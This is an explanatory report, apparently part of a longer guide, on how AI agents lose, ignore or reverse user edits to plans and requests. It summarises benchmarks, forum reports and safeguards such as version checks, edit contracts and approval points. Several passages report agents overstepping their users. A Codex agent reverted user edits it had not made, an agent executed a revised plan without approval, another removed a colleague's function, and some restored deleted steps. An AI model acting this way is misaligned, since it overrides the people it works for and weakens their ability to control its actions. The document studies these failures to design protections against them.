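Instead of checking afterwards, software can hand the agent one step at a time. The study of declared plans tested several such programs. The one closest to a user-edited plan carries out a fixed list without replanning. These are its success rates next to those of agents that merely had the plan in their context:

| Tasks | Model | Plan in context | Fixed plan, enforced |
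|---|---|---|---|
| Household | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48% | 56% |
| Household | Qwen3.6-35B | 54% | 55% |
| Household | Gemma-4-26B | 15% | 52% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47% | 37% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 34% | 36% |
| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 30% | 29% |

Enforcing a fixed plan helped Gemma greatly on household tasks, but on WebArena it made little difference to two models and hurt the third. A program that carries out several plans and keeps the best result raised DeepSeek's success on household tasks much further, from 48% to 92%. This approach would not suit the workshop, because the agent can't send three sets of invitations and then choose one.

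Handing out steps also doesn't stop an agent from doing forbidden work inside a permitted step. If the workshop agent receives only "Book a caterer" and finds it needs an address, it could book a venue. The software would need to check actions as well as steps, for example by blocking any venue booking until the user allows one.

### Changing the request during a run

The coding agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment had the altered plan from the beginning, whereas an agent whose user intervenes later has already been working towards something else. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied these later interventions with a benchmark called InterruptBench, although their users changed the request and not the steps of a plan.

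The benchmark has 165 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Each task has three versions, in which the user either adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a requirement. To decide when to send the user's message, the researchers ran the agent on the initial request and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of that run, inserted the message and let the agent continue.

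The table gives success on the final request, calculated from the paper's counts. The figures in brackets are for agents that never received the message.

| Model | Requirement added | Mistake corrected | Requirement withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
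| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Every model used the messages to some extent. Corrections made the biggest difference, since an agent that keeps looking for the wrong product or date will almost always fail. Withdrawn requirements made the least difference, because a result that meets an unnecessary condition may still be correct.

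The study measures how often agents succeed after a change. It has no runs in which the agent knew the full request from the start, so it can't show how much the change itself lowers their success rate. Opus failed on 45% of the tasks with an added requirement, but some of those tasks may have been too hard for it even if it had known the requirement from the start.

Zou and colleagues also measured how quickly agents recovered. If τᵢ is the number of actions between the message and success on task *i*, and *N* is the number of tasks, the success rate within *k* actions is

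*SR*(*k*) = (number of tasks with τᵢ ≤ *k*) / *N*

When the user added a requirement, Opus succeeded about 50% of the time within ten actions and 55% within thirty. The other models' success rates also leveled off after about ten actions. An agent that hasn't succeeded by then is unlikely to, so it may be a good time to ask the user for help.

An added requirement changed the average number of actions by less than one, but it often made the models write more. Opus wrote 8% more and Haiku 44% more than in runs that never received the message. Haiku's extra output was greatest on tasks where it failed with or without the message. Opus wrote 28% less after either a correction or a withdrawal.

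In a separate test, users sent up to three messages that mixed the three types of change. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no message to 21% after one, 36% after two and 42% after three. Each message supplied information the task required, so these gains don't mean that interrupting an agent more often improves its work. DeepSeek's success rate did not improve after the third message (21.2% after two and 20.6% after three), which suggests it had trouble combining the changes.

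The paper also reports that large models do better when the message comes late, while small models do worse. The evidence for small models is doubtful because the published table has identical figures for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four interruption points, including the results for each website.

In one task, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, and partway through asked to start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated both routes before answering. An agent planning the workshop can make the same mistake if it acknowledges the new date but then books hotel rooms based on replies to the old date.

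### Results with newer models

The strongest models in these studies are now about a year old. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They saved an agent's state partway through a task and continued from there twice, once with a change and once without, which gave them the control that InterruptBench lacks. The changes included new code from a colleague, a tool that worked differently, a newly revealed requirement and a revised goal.

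| Model | Success without a change | Success after a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 13% |

All 17 agents did worse after a change, and none scored above zero on two of the twelve types of change, outdated evidence and changed tools. Part of the drop comes from stricter marking, since the changed runs had to pass extra checks, such as looking at the current state before editing. But some failures were plainly the agent's fault. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a function that a colleague had just added, and all 39 original tests still passed.

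The best models handled code that a user had added to the section the model was editing much better than they handled newly revealed requirements. Kimi-K3 and Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded both with and without the added code in over 60% of cases, while the best result on the same measure for new requirements was 16%. Late changes were also harder for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 20 percentage points lower at the last three interruption points than at the first three, the reverse of what Zou and colleagues report for large models.

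Results look better when the user waits for the agent to finish a round of work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 recent models 61 programming tasks and revealed the requirements in stages. When a request contained information the agent could not have known earlier, the agent met it on the first attempt 77% of the time. Across all models, 52% of finished programs met every requirement, compared with 40% when the agent received all the requirements at once. Each new request also gave the agent another working session, so the staging itself may not explain the gain.

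Agents were worse at keeping everything working together. Eleven percent of the requirements that had already passed their tests failed a later check. When a stage failed and the user reported the problem, the agent fixed the whole program within two attempts only 15% of the time. After a user's edit, an agent should therefore test the newest edit and retest the earlier ones.

Developers can also train a model to handle interruptions. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research agent whose training examples include corrected facts, new priorities, changed deadlines and unrelated questions. The model learns to identify what a message changes and which finished work is still valid, and then updates its task list while other work continues.

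Huang and colleagues tested three aids for models already in use on five of their agents. They first told the agent that something had changed, then also gave it a fresh view of the current state, and finally also removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised the share of cases in which an agent succeeded both with and without the change by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11% and 18%. Removing the old conversation added the most for four of the five agents. Raising the token limit from 4 million to 16 million helped far less, adding under 0.3 points.

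Removing the old conversation may help for the same reason reminders do, since both make the current instructions a larger part of what the model reads. After the user deletes the venue booking from the plan, the workshop agent could drop its earlier discussion of venues and keep the edited plan. It would still need the list of executed steps, or it might have no record that it has already promised the guests a date.

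## How user edits get lost or reversed

Suppose the user deletes the venue booking and the agent books a venue anyway. Any of four faults could have caused this, and they need different remedies. Repeating the edit in chat helps if the agent never received it, but not if the agent received it and decided that the user was wrong. The agent's log should help to tell the faults apart:

| Cause | What happens in the workshop task | What the log should contain |
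|---|---|---|
| The edit never reaches the agent | The agent loads a copy of the plan that still includes step 4 | Only the old plan |
| The model works from an older plan | The agent has the edited plan, but the model follows the original, which is still in its context | Both plans |
| A repair restores the step | The caterer needs an address, so the agent adds a venue booking | The edited plan, then a revision that adds the step |
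| The agent overrules the edit | The agent decides that the deletion was a mistake | Reasoning that mentions the deletion and rejects it |

### Edits that never reach the agent

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, has a Plan mode in which an agent writes its plan to a text file. The user can edit the file and click "Build" to have an agent carry out the plan. In 2025 and 2026, several users reported on Cursor's support forum that agents ignored their edits. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common the problem was.

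In the thread *Models ignore manual plan edits*, a user of an October 2025 version of Cursor described correcting the folders in a plan where an agent was to save some documentation. The user then attached the full plan to a separate chat and asked another agent to carry out only that step, but it saved the files in the old folders. Cursor's staff replied that manual edits didn't always sync when agents carried out or changed a plan, and suggested keeping plans in ordinary files outside Plan mode.

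*Isn't manually editing an agent plan supported?* describes a user who changed the title of a dialog box in the plan file, after which the agent built the box with the old title. When the user asked for the same change in chat, the agent updated the file and used the new title. Since the model could follow the instruction when it came through chat, the fault was probably in how the software handled the file. Staff confirmed the problem and recommended making changes through chat.

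*Agent Build*, a 2026 thread about Cursor's new agents window, gives the fullest explanation. The user edited a plan and clicked "Build", but the agent ignored the edits, and when it finished, the plan reverted to its original text. Staff said this looked like the return of a bug they had already fixed. The build read the plan from disk, so it missed edits that existed only in the open editor, and the agent then overwrote the file. Saving afterwards didn't help, because the editor had already synced with the overwritten file.

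The same user later found that the rollback was visible only if the plan had not been saved to the workspace. With a saved plan, the agent still ignored the edits but the text stayed as the user had left it, so a small omission was easy to miss. Staff fixed the visible rollback and asked the user to check whether the agent now applied the edits, but they still advised repeating important edits in a message after the build. Fixing the rollback alone would remove the clearest sign that an edit had failed. A message sent after the build can get code changed again, but it comes too late for some tasks, since the workshop agent might already have paid for a venue.

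Asking the agent in chat to change the plan can also fail. In *Plan mode cannot edit plan files (.plan.md) even though it's supposed to*, staff acknowledged that Plan mode sometimes became unable to edit its own plan files. A user in *Plan mode no longer updates plan files* reported that the agent described agreed changes in the chat without writing them to the file. In *Plan mode*, an agent couldn't find a plan it had just written because the user hadn't saved it, and staff recommended saving the plan before asking for changes.

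Some agents leave small changes out of the plan by design. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) describes a design agent that works in the same file as the user. Its instructions are to keep its plan in most cases and update it only if the user's action clearly conflicts with the plan's overall direction. This rule is reasonable for a plan of one or two general lines, but an agent applying it to the workshop plan might dismiss the deletion of one of the eight steps as a minor change.

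AMBIPOM avoids the syncing problem by keeping one plan for its chat and its graph editor. He and colleagues explain that when a user edits the graph directly, software makes the change without involving the language model, and both panels update immediately. *Transfiver* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) makes this idea a general requirement. Many systems let users edit one record while the model works from another, so a correction may have no effect. The paper proposes a single record that the user edits and the model works from. It tests this by saving the record, loading it into a fresh copy of the system, and giving the original and the copy the same input. If their behaviour differs by more than chance, something outside the record is influencing one of them.

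Park and colleagues have built only a small demonstration, but developers could run a similar test on a planning agent by giving a new agent only the edited plan and the list of executed steps. If the original agent books a venue and the new one doesn't, the original is probably relying on something else, such as the old plan in its conversation history.

### Older plans that stay in the context

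Zhou and colleagues point out that most agents leave the old plan in their context when they revise it, so the model has to work out which parts still apply. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models on 125 tasks, including programming, arithmetic and database queries. The model either received the final request directly or talked with a simulated user who added, replaced and withdrew requirements until they arrived at the same request.

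The models got 58–64% of the tasks fully right when they received the request directly, but only 18–26% after the conversations with the most changes. Conversation length explains little of this drop. In a separate comparison that gave partial credit, the average score was 0.778 for a direct request, 0.734 when the user gave the final request at the start and then kept confirming that nothing had changed, and 0.469 in conversations of that same length with real changes.

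Not all of these failures came from following withdrawn instructions. When a user deleted a requirement, the agent often left it out of the answer. In tasks that involved calling software functions, a common mistake after a replacement was putting the new value in the wrong field. For example, an agent might enter the caterer's address as the workshop's.

Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help. Two programs that summarised it scored 0.354 and 0.392, compared with 0.367 for the untouched conversation. Zhang, Cao and colleagues suggest that a summary can preserve conclusions the model drew from an instruction that no longer applies. For example, a summary of the workshop conversation might leave out the venue booking but keep a catering budget that assumes the company is paying for a venue.

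The program StateForge keeps a list of current requirements, removes conclusions that depended on old ones, and places the list just before the user's latest message. This raised the score to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 for a direct request. The list sat alongside the full conversation, so the old instructions may still have interfered. Ordinary recaps that used as many model calls and tokens did about as well as StateForge, so its format may not matter much.

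Another approach is to correct the old text itself. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, gave three models 40 questions to answer from files, and changed a file just after the agent had read it. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| What the agent received after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
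| A notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The exact changes, which it had to view before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| A corrected context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice usually worked only if the agent then reread the file. With GLM 5.2, agents that reread it answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases, while those that didn't were correct in 6 of 22. The method in the last row, Concord, records which file and version each passage came from. When a file changes, Concord corrects the passage if the change is small; otherwise, it removes the passage and tells the agent to read the file again. It used 46% fewer tokens than showing the exact changes.

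Concord could therefore update a plan that the agent had read from a file. But it doesn't correct plans, summaries or decisions the agent based on outdated text, so an earlier message in which the agent proposed booking a venue would remain. The prototype also detects only changes made through one editing tool, so it would miss edits the user makes in another program.

*Experience Rot* (2026) also finds that notices have little effect. Agents that had learned to use a service before an update succeeded on 46% of later tasks, and on 50% when version numbers and a notice told them about the update. When the task message told them to consult the documentation, they succeeded on 99%, but on only 25% if the documentation lacked the answer. A message saying "the plan has changed" may therefore help less than "read the current plan before your next action". Even that instruction helps only if the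 plan contains what the agent needs, such as the address of the company's room.

An agent can also clear out its own context. In an example from *Editing as Language* (2026), a coding agent drops four outdated readings of a function, keeps the latest one, and shortens or removes other material, cutting its context from 41,100 tokens to 29,000. A planning agent could drop old versions of its plan in the same way, but it might drop the user's edit by mistake. The paper's system locks some blocks, such as its basic instructions, and a developer could lock the user's edits too.

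An agent may also treat approval of an old plan as approval of a revised one. In *Plan Mode keeps executing without planning*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool describes asking for a new plan in a conversation that already contained one. The agent changed the old plan and began carrying it out without showing the user the new version. The user thought the agent was relying on the earlier approval. Tying each approval to one version of the plan would prevent this.

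### Repairs that bring back a deleted step

An agent that sees only the edited plan can still restore a venue booking the user deleted, because the caterer needs an address. Classical planners do this unless the agent writes the deletion as a constraint, and a language model can make the same repair through common-sense reasoning.

Hiding the old plan may make this more likely. If the user deletes the venue booking and asks AMBIPOM for a targeted revision of the caterer and invitation steps, the model receives two steps that need a venue and no record that the user deleted the booking. How often a model would then restore the booking is unknown because AMBIPOM's benchmark had no deletions.

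Even if the agent no longer has the rest of the old plan, it needs a record of what the user deleted and preferably why, such as "The user removed the venue booking because the company has its own room".

The reason can also help distinguish this fault from a deliberate override. If the agent stops restoring the booking once it learns about the company's room, it was probably filling a gap in the plan. If it keeps restoring the booking, it is overriding the user deliberately.

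### Agents that overrule the user

In the October 2025 post *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user reports that OpenAI's coding agent reverted file edits the user made while it was working. The user describes this as a repeatable form of "clean up", so the agent may have treated unfamiliar changes as clutter without considering whether they were right.

OpenAI's instructions for Codex forbid this. In a copy published as *gpt 5 codex prompt*, the model must never revert changes it didn't make unless the user asks, and must stop and ask how to proceed if unexpected changes appear while it is working. Tech Dev Notes reproduces a later version with the same rules. I don't know whether the agent in the report had these instructions, and they only work if the model follows them.

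Deferring to the user can also be a mistake. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, tested nine coding models with user edits that conflicted with the task. The edits in their benchmark, SWE-Touch, are to code instead of plans, but the agent must similarly decide whether to keep or replace them. In a collection of real coding sessions, 59% included code changes by the user.

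The main test used 200 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. For nearly all of them, a separate agent wrote a plausible but wrong edit, averaging seven changed lines. The researchers checked that the known solution would not work with the edit in place. When the tested agent reached the relevant code, the test software inserted the edit and sent a message from a simulated user who believed it was correct. It did this up to three times, and the third message told the agent to stop reverting the change.

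The average share of problems solved fell by 7.7 percentage points, from 74.2% to 66.5%. The drop ranged from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. The table shows six of the nine models. Its last column covers runs where the model failed with the edits but had solved the same problem without them.

| Model | Solved without edits | Solved with conflicting edits | Failures in which the agent changed or removed the user's code |
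|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 52.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 49.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 18.0% |

Tan and colleagues also gave seven of the models small edits that helped with the task without completing it. The average success rate barely changed (75.1% without the edits and 75.0% with them), while conflicting edits lowered the same models' success rate by 7.2 points. The presence of someone else's code alone therefore doesn't explain the drop. The comparison is imperfect because the helpful edits arrived only once. But in a smaller test with four models, a single conflicting edit lowered success by 4.0 points on average, close to the 4.6-point drop from three.

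The researchers audited 526 runs that failed on problems the model had previously solved. In 63.3%, the user's conflicting code was still in place at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent replaced it with something else that was wrong, and in 11.6% it corrected only part of the problem. GPT 5.5 labelled the runs without being told which model had produced each one. Two separate labelling passes agreed on the main cause in 93.9% of cases.

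Telling the agent about the edit didn't reliably help. Inserting the code without telling the agent lowered four models' success by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Adding the user's message improved GLM 5.1's result slightly but made the other three models do worse. But the message defended the incorrect edit, so a neutral notice might have had a different effect.

Models that challenged the edit more often tended to lose less performance. Claude Opus 4.8, which solved the most problems, typically reverted the user's code and rewrote that part of the file. This would count as a failure in a test of edit preservation, but SWE-Touch rewards it because every conflicting edit is wrong by design. The test with helpful edits doesn't penalise it either, because it counts solved problems, not whether the user's code survived. An agent that could solve the problems alone might score well on both tests while always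 discarding the user's changes.

The lesson applies only partly to plans. A coding agent can compare an edit with a bug report and run tests, but no test can establish that a workshop needs an outside venue. If the user deletes the venue booking because they think the company's room is free, the agent may discover that another team has reserved it, which is a factual error much like a wrong line of code. But if the user simply prefers the office, the agent has nothing to correct.

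### Version checks and merging

A version check can stop an agent from writing over an edit it hasn't read. The agent notes the plan's version when it reads it, and the software refuses to save the agent's change if the version is different by then. The code editor Zed does this for files by comparing a file's modification time with the time recorded when the agent last read it (*Fix stale edits (#42895)*). If the times differ, Zed rejects the edit and tells the agent to read the file again. A change to the computer's clock can cause a false alarm, which Concord avoids by comparing a code calculated from the file's contents.

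Checking the file would not have been enough in the Cursor case, because the user's edits were still unsaved in the open editor. The version number has to change as soon as the user makes an edit. Even then, the check only ensures that the agent has the latest plan. The agent can still restore the venue booking after reading the plan.

If the user and the agent have both changed the plan, software can try a three-way merge, which keeps both sets of changes when they affect different lines. This prevents either side from erasing the other's work, but the combined plan may not make sense. Suppose the user deletes step 4, which books a venue, while the agent changes step 5 to "Book a caterer for the venue from step 4". The merge could succeed and leave a caterer booking that refers to a missing step. If the agent instead adds "Reserve a function room" at the end, the merge could keep that step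 too, which would effectively undo the user's deletion.

*REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a merge can succeed and still produce a faulty document. The researchers used Git, the standard version-control program, to merge language models' edits into documents that had changed in the meantime. All 176 merges that the agents attempted went through without a conflict, but 123 of them saved a fault that the researchers had planted. Git succeeded in all 36 runs where the other changes were compatible with the agent's, which is the job it was designed for. Only 17 of the remaining 144 runs succeeded; these tested whether changes stayed within the instruction or preserved protected text.

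### Permissions tied to a version

RevGuard, the system Chen and colleagues built, adds a written permission for each edit, which they call a contract:

*C* = (*v*, *R*, *W*, *A*, *B*, *P*)

Here *v* is the version of the document, *R* and *W* list what the agent may read and write, *A* lists the files it may change, *B* is the maximum number of changed lines, and *P* contains the exact text that must remain. If the instruction is to change a paper's title, the contract might allow two changed lines in one file and protect the author's name and the section labels.

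One language model drafts the contract from the user's instruction, and a second reviews it. Ordinary software then corrects the format, checks that the protected text occurs in the document, and activates the contract. When the agent prepares a change, the software tests a preview of it against the contract. The software saves only the version that passed, and only if the document hasn't changed since. The agent cannot loosen the contract after preparing a change.

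In the first test, two models made small edits to documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language, while the software introduced faults such as removing a protected passage. No faults got through in the 144 runs, and the agents completed the requested edit in 136 of them. A larger test compared contracts with simpler methods, using 30 tasks and three models. The researchers added the Git runs later, on the same tasks.

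| Method | Successful runs | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Change exact text, with no further check | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Change text tied to the content the agent read | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Git three-way merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

The second model made some contracts less restrictive without weakening their protections, but it didn't raise the success rate. In one run, the system couldn't produce a valid contract and refused to edit. Chen and colleagues had required a complete contract in every reviewed run, so they call the larger test inconclusive on that stronger claim. After a correction, all 48 runs in a further test had valid contracts, and 47 succeeded.

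These results are strong for the kinds of fault tested, but the documents and edits were simple. A contract can also be too strict. In the first test, agents succeeded in 44 of 48 runs with contracts written by the researchers and in 46 of 48 with either kind of model-written contract. A contract can also permit the wrong change. For example, one agent was supposed to change a heading but altered the same words in a nearby comment, which the contract's two-line limit allowed.

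For the workshop plan, a contract could protect a step that the user had reworded by requiring its exact text to survive. Deletions are harder to protect, since they leave no text behind. The software could forbid the agent to add steps, but that would also prevent it from adding "ask for the room's address". A contract for plans would also need to list effects that no new step may have, such as hiring an outside venue.

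### Marking edits and limiting what the agent can change

To protect a user's edits, the software has to record who made each change. A plan could store whether the user or the agent last changed each step, along with a separate list of the steps the user deleted. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) goes further by linking each requirement to the user's exact words in a stored message that nobody can alter. At each new message, the agent discards the remaining plan and draws up the current requirements again, each of which must have such a link.

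Software checks that the passage exists, but a language model still interprets it, so a misunderstanding can pass the check. A direct edit to the plan also produces no message to cite, so the software would need to record one, such as "The user deleted step 4", and treat it like any other user message.

Once edits are marked, the software can lock them. *Plover* protects executed steps, and extending that protection to steps the user has edited would stop the agent from rewording or removing them. The lock should block only changes the agent makes on its own, because users sometimes change their minds about their edits. If the user writes "Order lunch for 45" and later says that 40 people are coming, the agent needs to be able to update the step.

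Developers can also protect a user's edits by limiting the tools an agent has. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Plan mode for Microsoft Excel. In early trials, a single agent that both planned and executed the task sometimes tried to edit the plan during execution. Microsoft therefore split the work between two agents. The one that carries out the plan can read it and mark steps as done, but has no tool for changing it.

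*Bloom* (2025) describes an exercise coach with a similar restriction. Its chat agent can add and delete individual workouts but cannot generate a new weekly plan, because early tests showed that errors could destroy much of the existing plan. Neither account gives error rates. The restriction also has a drawback, since in AMBIPOM's benchmark, regenerating a plan handled structural changes far better than small operations did.

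A read-only plan protects the text but not the outcome, so the software still has to check the agent's actions against the user's edits.

### When to ask the user

The agent should ask the user when an edit leaves no workable plan or seems to rest on a mistake. Codex's rule of stopping at every unexpected change would be too broad for a plan that users are supposed to edit, because some edits, such as rewording the invitation, need no clarification.

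The agent should also tell the user what it has found. In SWE-Touch, the simulated user was confident and wrong, so asking "Are you sure?" would probably have led the user to defend the edit again. Saying "Another team has the company's room on 12 May" gives the user a reason to reconsider. The user might choose another date, ask the other team to move, or allow an outside booking after all.

While the agent waits for an answer, it can carry on with steps that the answer won't affect. Once the user deletes the venue booking step, no such steps remain, because every pending step depends on a venue, directly or through other steps. The agent should therefore ask immediately, before it contacts the caterer.

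## Showing the user the revised plan

Once the agent has revised the workshop plan, it can show the user the revision and wait for approval, show it and carry on working, or make the change silently. Waiting lets the user stop a mistake before it has any effect, but it takes time and attention that the user delegated the task to save. None of the studies below tests all three policies on the same revisions, so the comparison has to combine experiments that each cover part of it.

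### Waiting for approval

Asking for approval is most useful when the user would otherwise have to clean up afterwards. In *ECHO*, Fu, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a slide editor that turns each request into a list of operations and changes the file only after the user confirms them. Before building it, they spoke to ten people who often make presentations, who described "trial-and-error anxiety", meaning that they could not steer AI tools reliably or recover quickly when a draft went wrong. In a test with 14 participants, scores on a standard workload questionnaire fell from 82.6 to 65.4. Confirmation may explain only part of this drop, because the editor also let users point at the item they meant, remembered their formatting habits and could restore the exact earlier file.

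Approval is less useful when the user can't tell whether a plan is right. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to supervise an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo in six simulated everyday tasks. About half could edit the agent's plan before the agent started, and the others had to accept it. Separately, about half could check and correct each action as the agent worked. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. The researchers counted that trust as well placed if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan.

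The table shows the effect of editing the plan when the agent then worked without supervision. In each pair, the first figure is for participants who could not edit the plan and the second is for those who could.

| Task | Average plan quality (out of 5) | Well-placed trust | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2.0 / 2.3 | 11% / 13% | 0% / 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 / 2.9 | 21% / 20% | 78% / 66% |
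| Book a television repair | 3.0 / 2.7 | 10% / 10% | 44% / 36% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 / 4.3 | 94% / 80% | 95% / 75% |
| Book flights | 5.0 / 4.6 | 87% / 90% | 98% / 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 / 4.7 | 81% / 85% | 6% / 3% |

Editing had a statistically significant effect on final results in only two tasks, helping with the currency exchanges and doing harm with the alarms. The agent had put both currency exchanges in one step, although it could take only one action per step, so the user had to split the step in two. Most participants left this fault in place. On average, editing made all three of the faultless plans worse.

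Participants' trust was well placed about half the time on average across the six tasks, whether or not they could edit the plans. Half of the original plans were faulty, so someone who trusted every plan would have scored about the same. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Taking part in planning increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

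Approving a plan does not replace checking important actions, because some mistakes appeared only when the agent acted. The plan for the trip to Japan was faultless, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among participants who could not edit the plan, 23% of those who could check each action got a correct result, compared with 6% of those who could not. Across all the tasks, 235 of 717 runs with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result.

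The model is old, and the participants judged plans for tasks the researchers had chosen. A user who has just deleted the venue booking knows the next plan must not contain it, so they should be better than the participants at noticing if it comes back. They don't have this advantage with mistakes elsewhere in the plan, such as a wrong date in the invitation.

Asking users to confirm an agent's work at a few well-timed points may work better than asking about everything. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents a model for choosing when an agent should pause, based on the time users need to confirm its work, diagnose an error, correct it and have the agent redo the affected steps. In a test with 48 participants, pausing at these points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Confirming every step would also stop errors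 from spreading, but the paper describes this as tedious.

### Repairing a plan in view of the user

*Plover* describes how users can approve changes to a plan after an agent has started. The system leaves executed steps unchanged and revises one pending step, a short series of them, or all of them. It shows the current and proposed plans side by side, with a summary of the differences and a reason for the revision. The proposed plan takes effect only after the user approves it.

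Plover lets users request a revision by editing the plan, writing an instruction or marking a screenshot. It also proposes a recovery step if the agent keeps repeating actions and the screen barely changes. It requires both signs because a repeated click may be a harmless retry, and an unchanged screen may just be loading.

The developers started with 38 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in earlier tests. When they ran these tasks again without help, 12 succeeded. They then repeated the other 26 with a person helping:

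| Result without help | Tasks | Full success with help | Partial success with help | Failure with help | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Failure | 16 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2.31 |
| Total | 26 | 17 | 6 | 3 | 2.04 |

The outcome improved in 23 of the 26 tasks. But the helper was the paper's first author, and the developers describe the result as an upper bound rather than typical user performance. Each correction took less than 30 seconds, which doesn't appear to include time spent watching for problems.

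The paper reports no second unaided run of the 26 tasks, so we don't know how many would have succeeded on another attempt without help. The number might not be negligible, since 12 of the 38 earlier failures succeeded unaided in the first stage. Some of those successes may be due to Plover's software, and tasks that have failed twice are probably harder than average. But even if only a fifth of the 26 had succeeded unaided, that would be about five tasks, compared with the 17 that succeeded with help.

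The experiment also does not isolate the value of approval, because it included no runs in which Plover applied the same revisions without waiting for approval. In three of the tasks that fully succeeded, the only remedy listed was a recovery step that Plover itself had proposed. Plover might have done just as well by showing those steps and continuing.

Two of the three remaining failures began with a badly structured plan, and the errors spread to later steps. The developers suggest that such tasks need help during planning, before the agent builds on the mistake. This is a reason for the agent to pause and show the user any revision that reorganises many steps, even if it could undo each step.

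### How checking declined in the AMBIPOM study

AMBIPOM applies a revision to the displayed plan immediately and posts a short summary of the steps added and removed, but nothing runs until the user starts it. In a study by He and colleagues, 13 people from one industry research lab used two versions of the system to correct eight plans, most of which had errors. The study took each person 70 to 171 minutes.

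Participants chose how to revise a plan by weighing effort, control and risk. Editing it by hand gave them the most control but took the most work. They used it for small corrections, but no one named it as their favourite. Asking the model to rewrite the whole plan took little effort but could change any part of it. One participant compared this to "rolling a dice" and avoided it for fear of ruining the plan. Having the model merge or split selected steps was a popular compromise.

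In AMBIPOM's benchmark, however, rewriting the whole plan produced the most workable plans. A clear comparison of the old and new versions might make that method less daunting, because the user could see what else had changed. One participant asked for a "visual difference" after each revision.

Early in the study, participants often recalculated numbers and inspected the results of individual steps. Later, as they grew tired and hurried to finish, they tended to accept results that looked plausible. Their average trust rating rose from 3.62 to 5.54 out of 7, but the first question was about language models' answers in general and the second was about the merge and split features.

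The researchers observed the decline in checking but did not count checks or report how many errors got through as a result. The decline is still notable because these participants used language models often and said they usually verified the output. More editing features also don't guarantee better plans. Participants got the right answer in 71% of tasks with the basic version of the system and 63% with the fuller one.

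Other small studies have similar findings. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports, from a preliminary study of 12 people, that users often don't notice when their checking lapses. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on. If users' attention declines like this, asking them to approve a trivial change may make them less likely to catch a serious one later.

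### Continuing without approval

An agent can show the user the revised plan and keep working without waiting for a response. This works best when the changed step is some way off and easy to undo. If the user asks for a different caterer while the agent is still collecting dates, the agent can post the revised plan and keep collecting. The user can object until the agent books the caterer, and the work isn't delayed.

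The same policy is riskier after the user deletes the venue booking. By then, the agent has finished steps 1 to 3 and may book the caterer next, so a notice could reach the user only seconds before the agent spends money. To make the notice useful, the agent would have to delay booking the caterer, which amounts to waiting for approval.

Keeping the earlier plan visible makes it easier for the user to object to the revision later. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that displays a coding agent's work as a set of branches. In one example, the agent had started building an application without asking about its design. The user told it to settle the details first, and the agent continued on a new branch while the old one stayed on screen in grey. This suits code, but returning to an earlier branch can't undo an action like sending an invitation.

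A notice also helps only if the user sees it in time. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate computers. The supervision method affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

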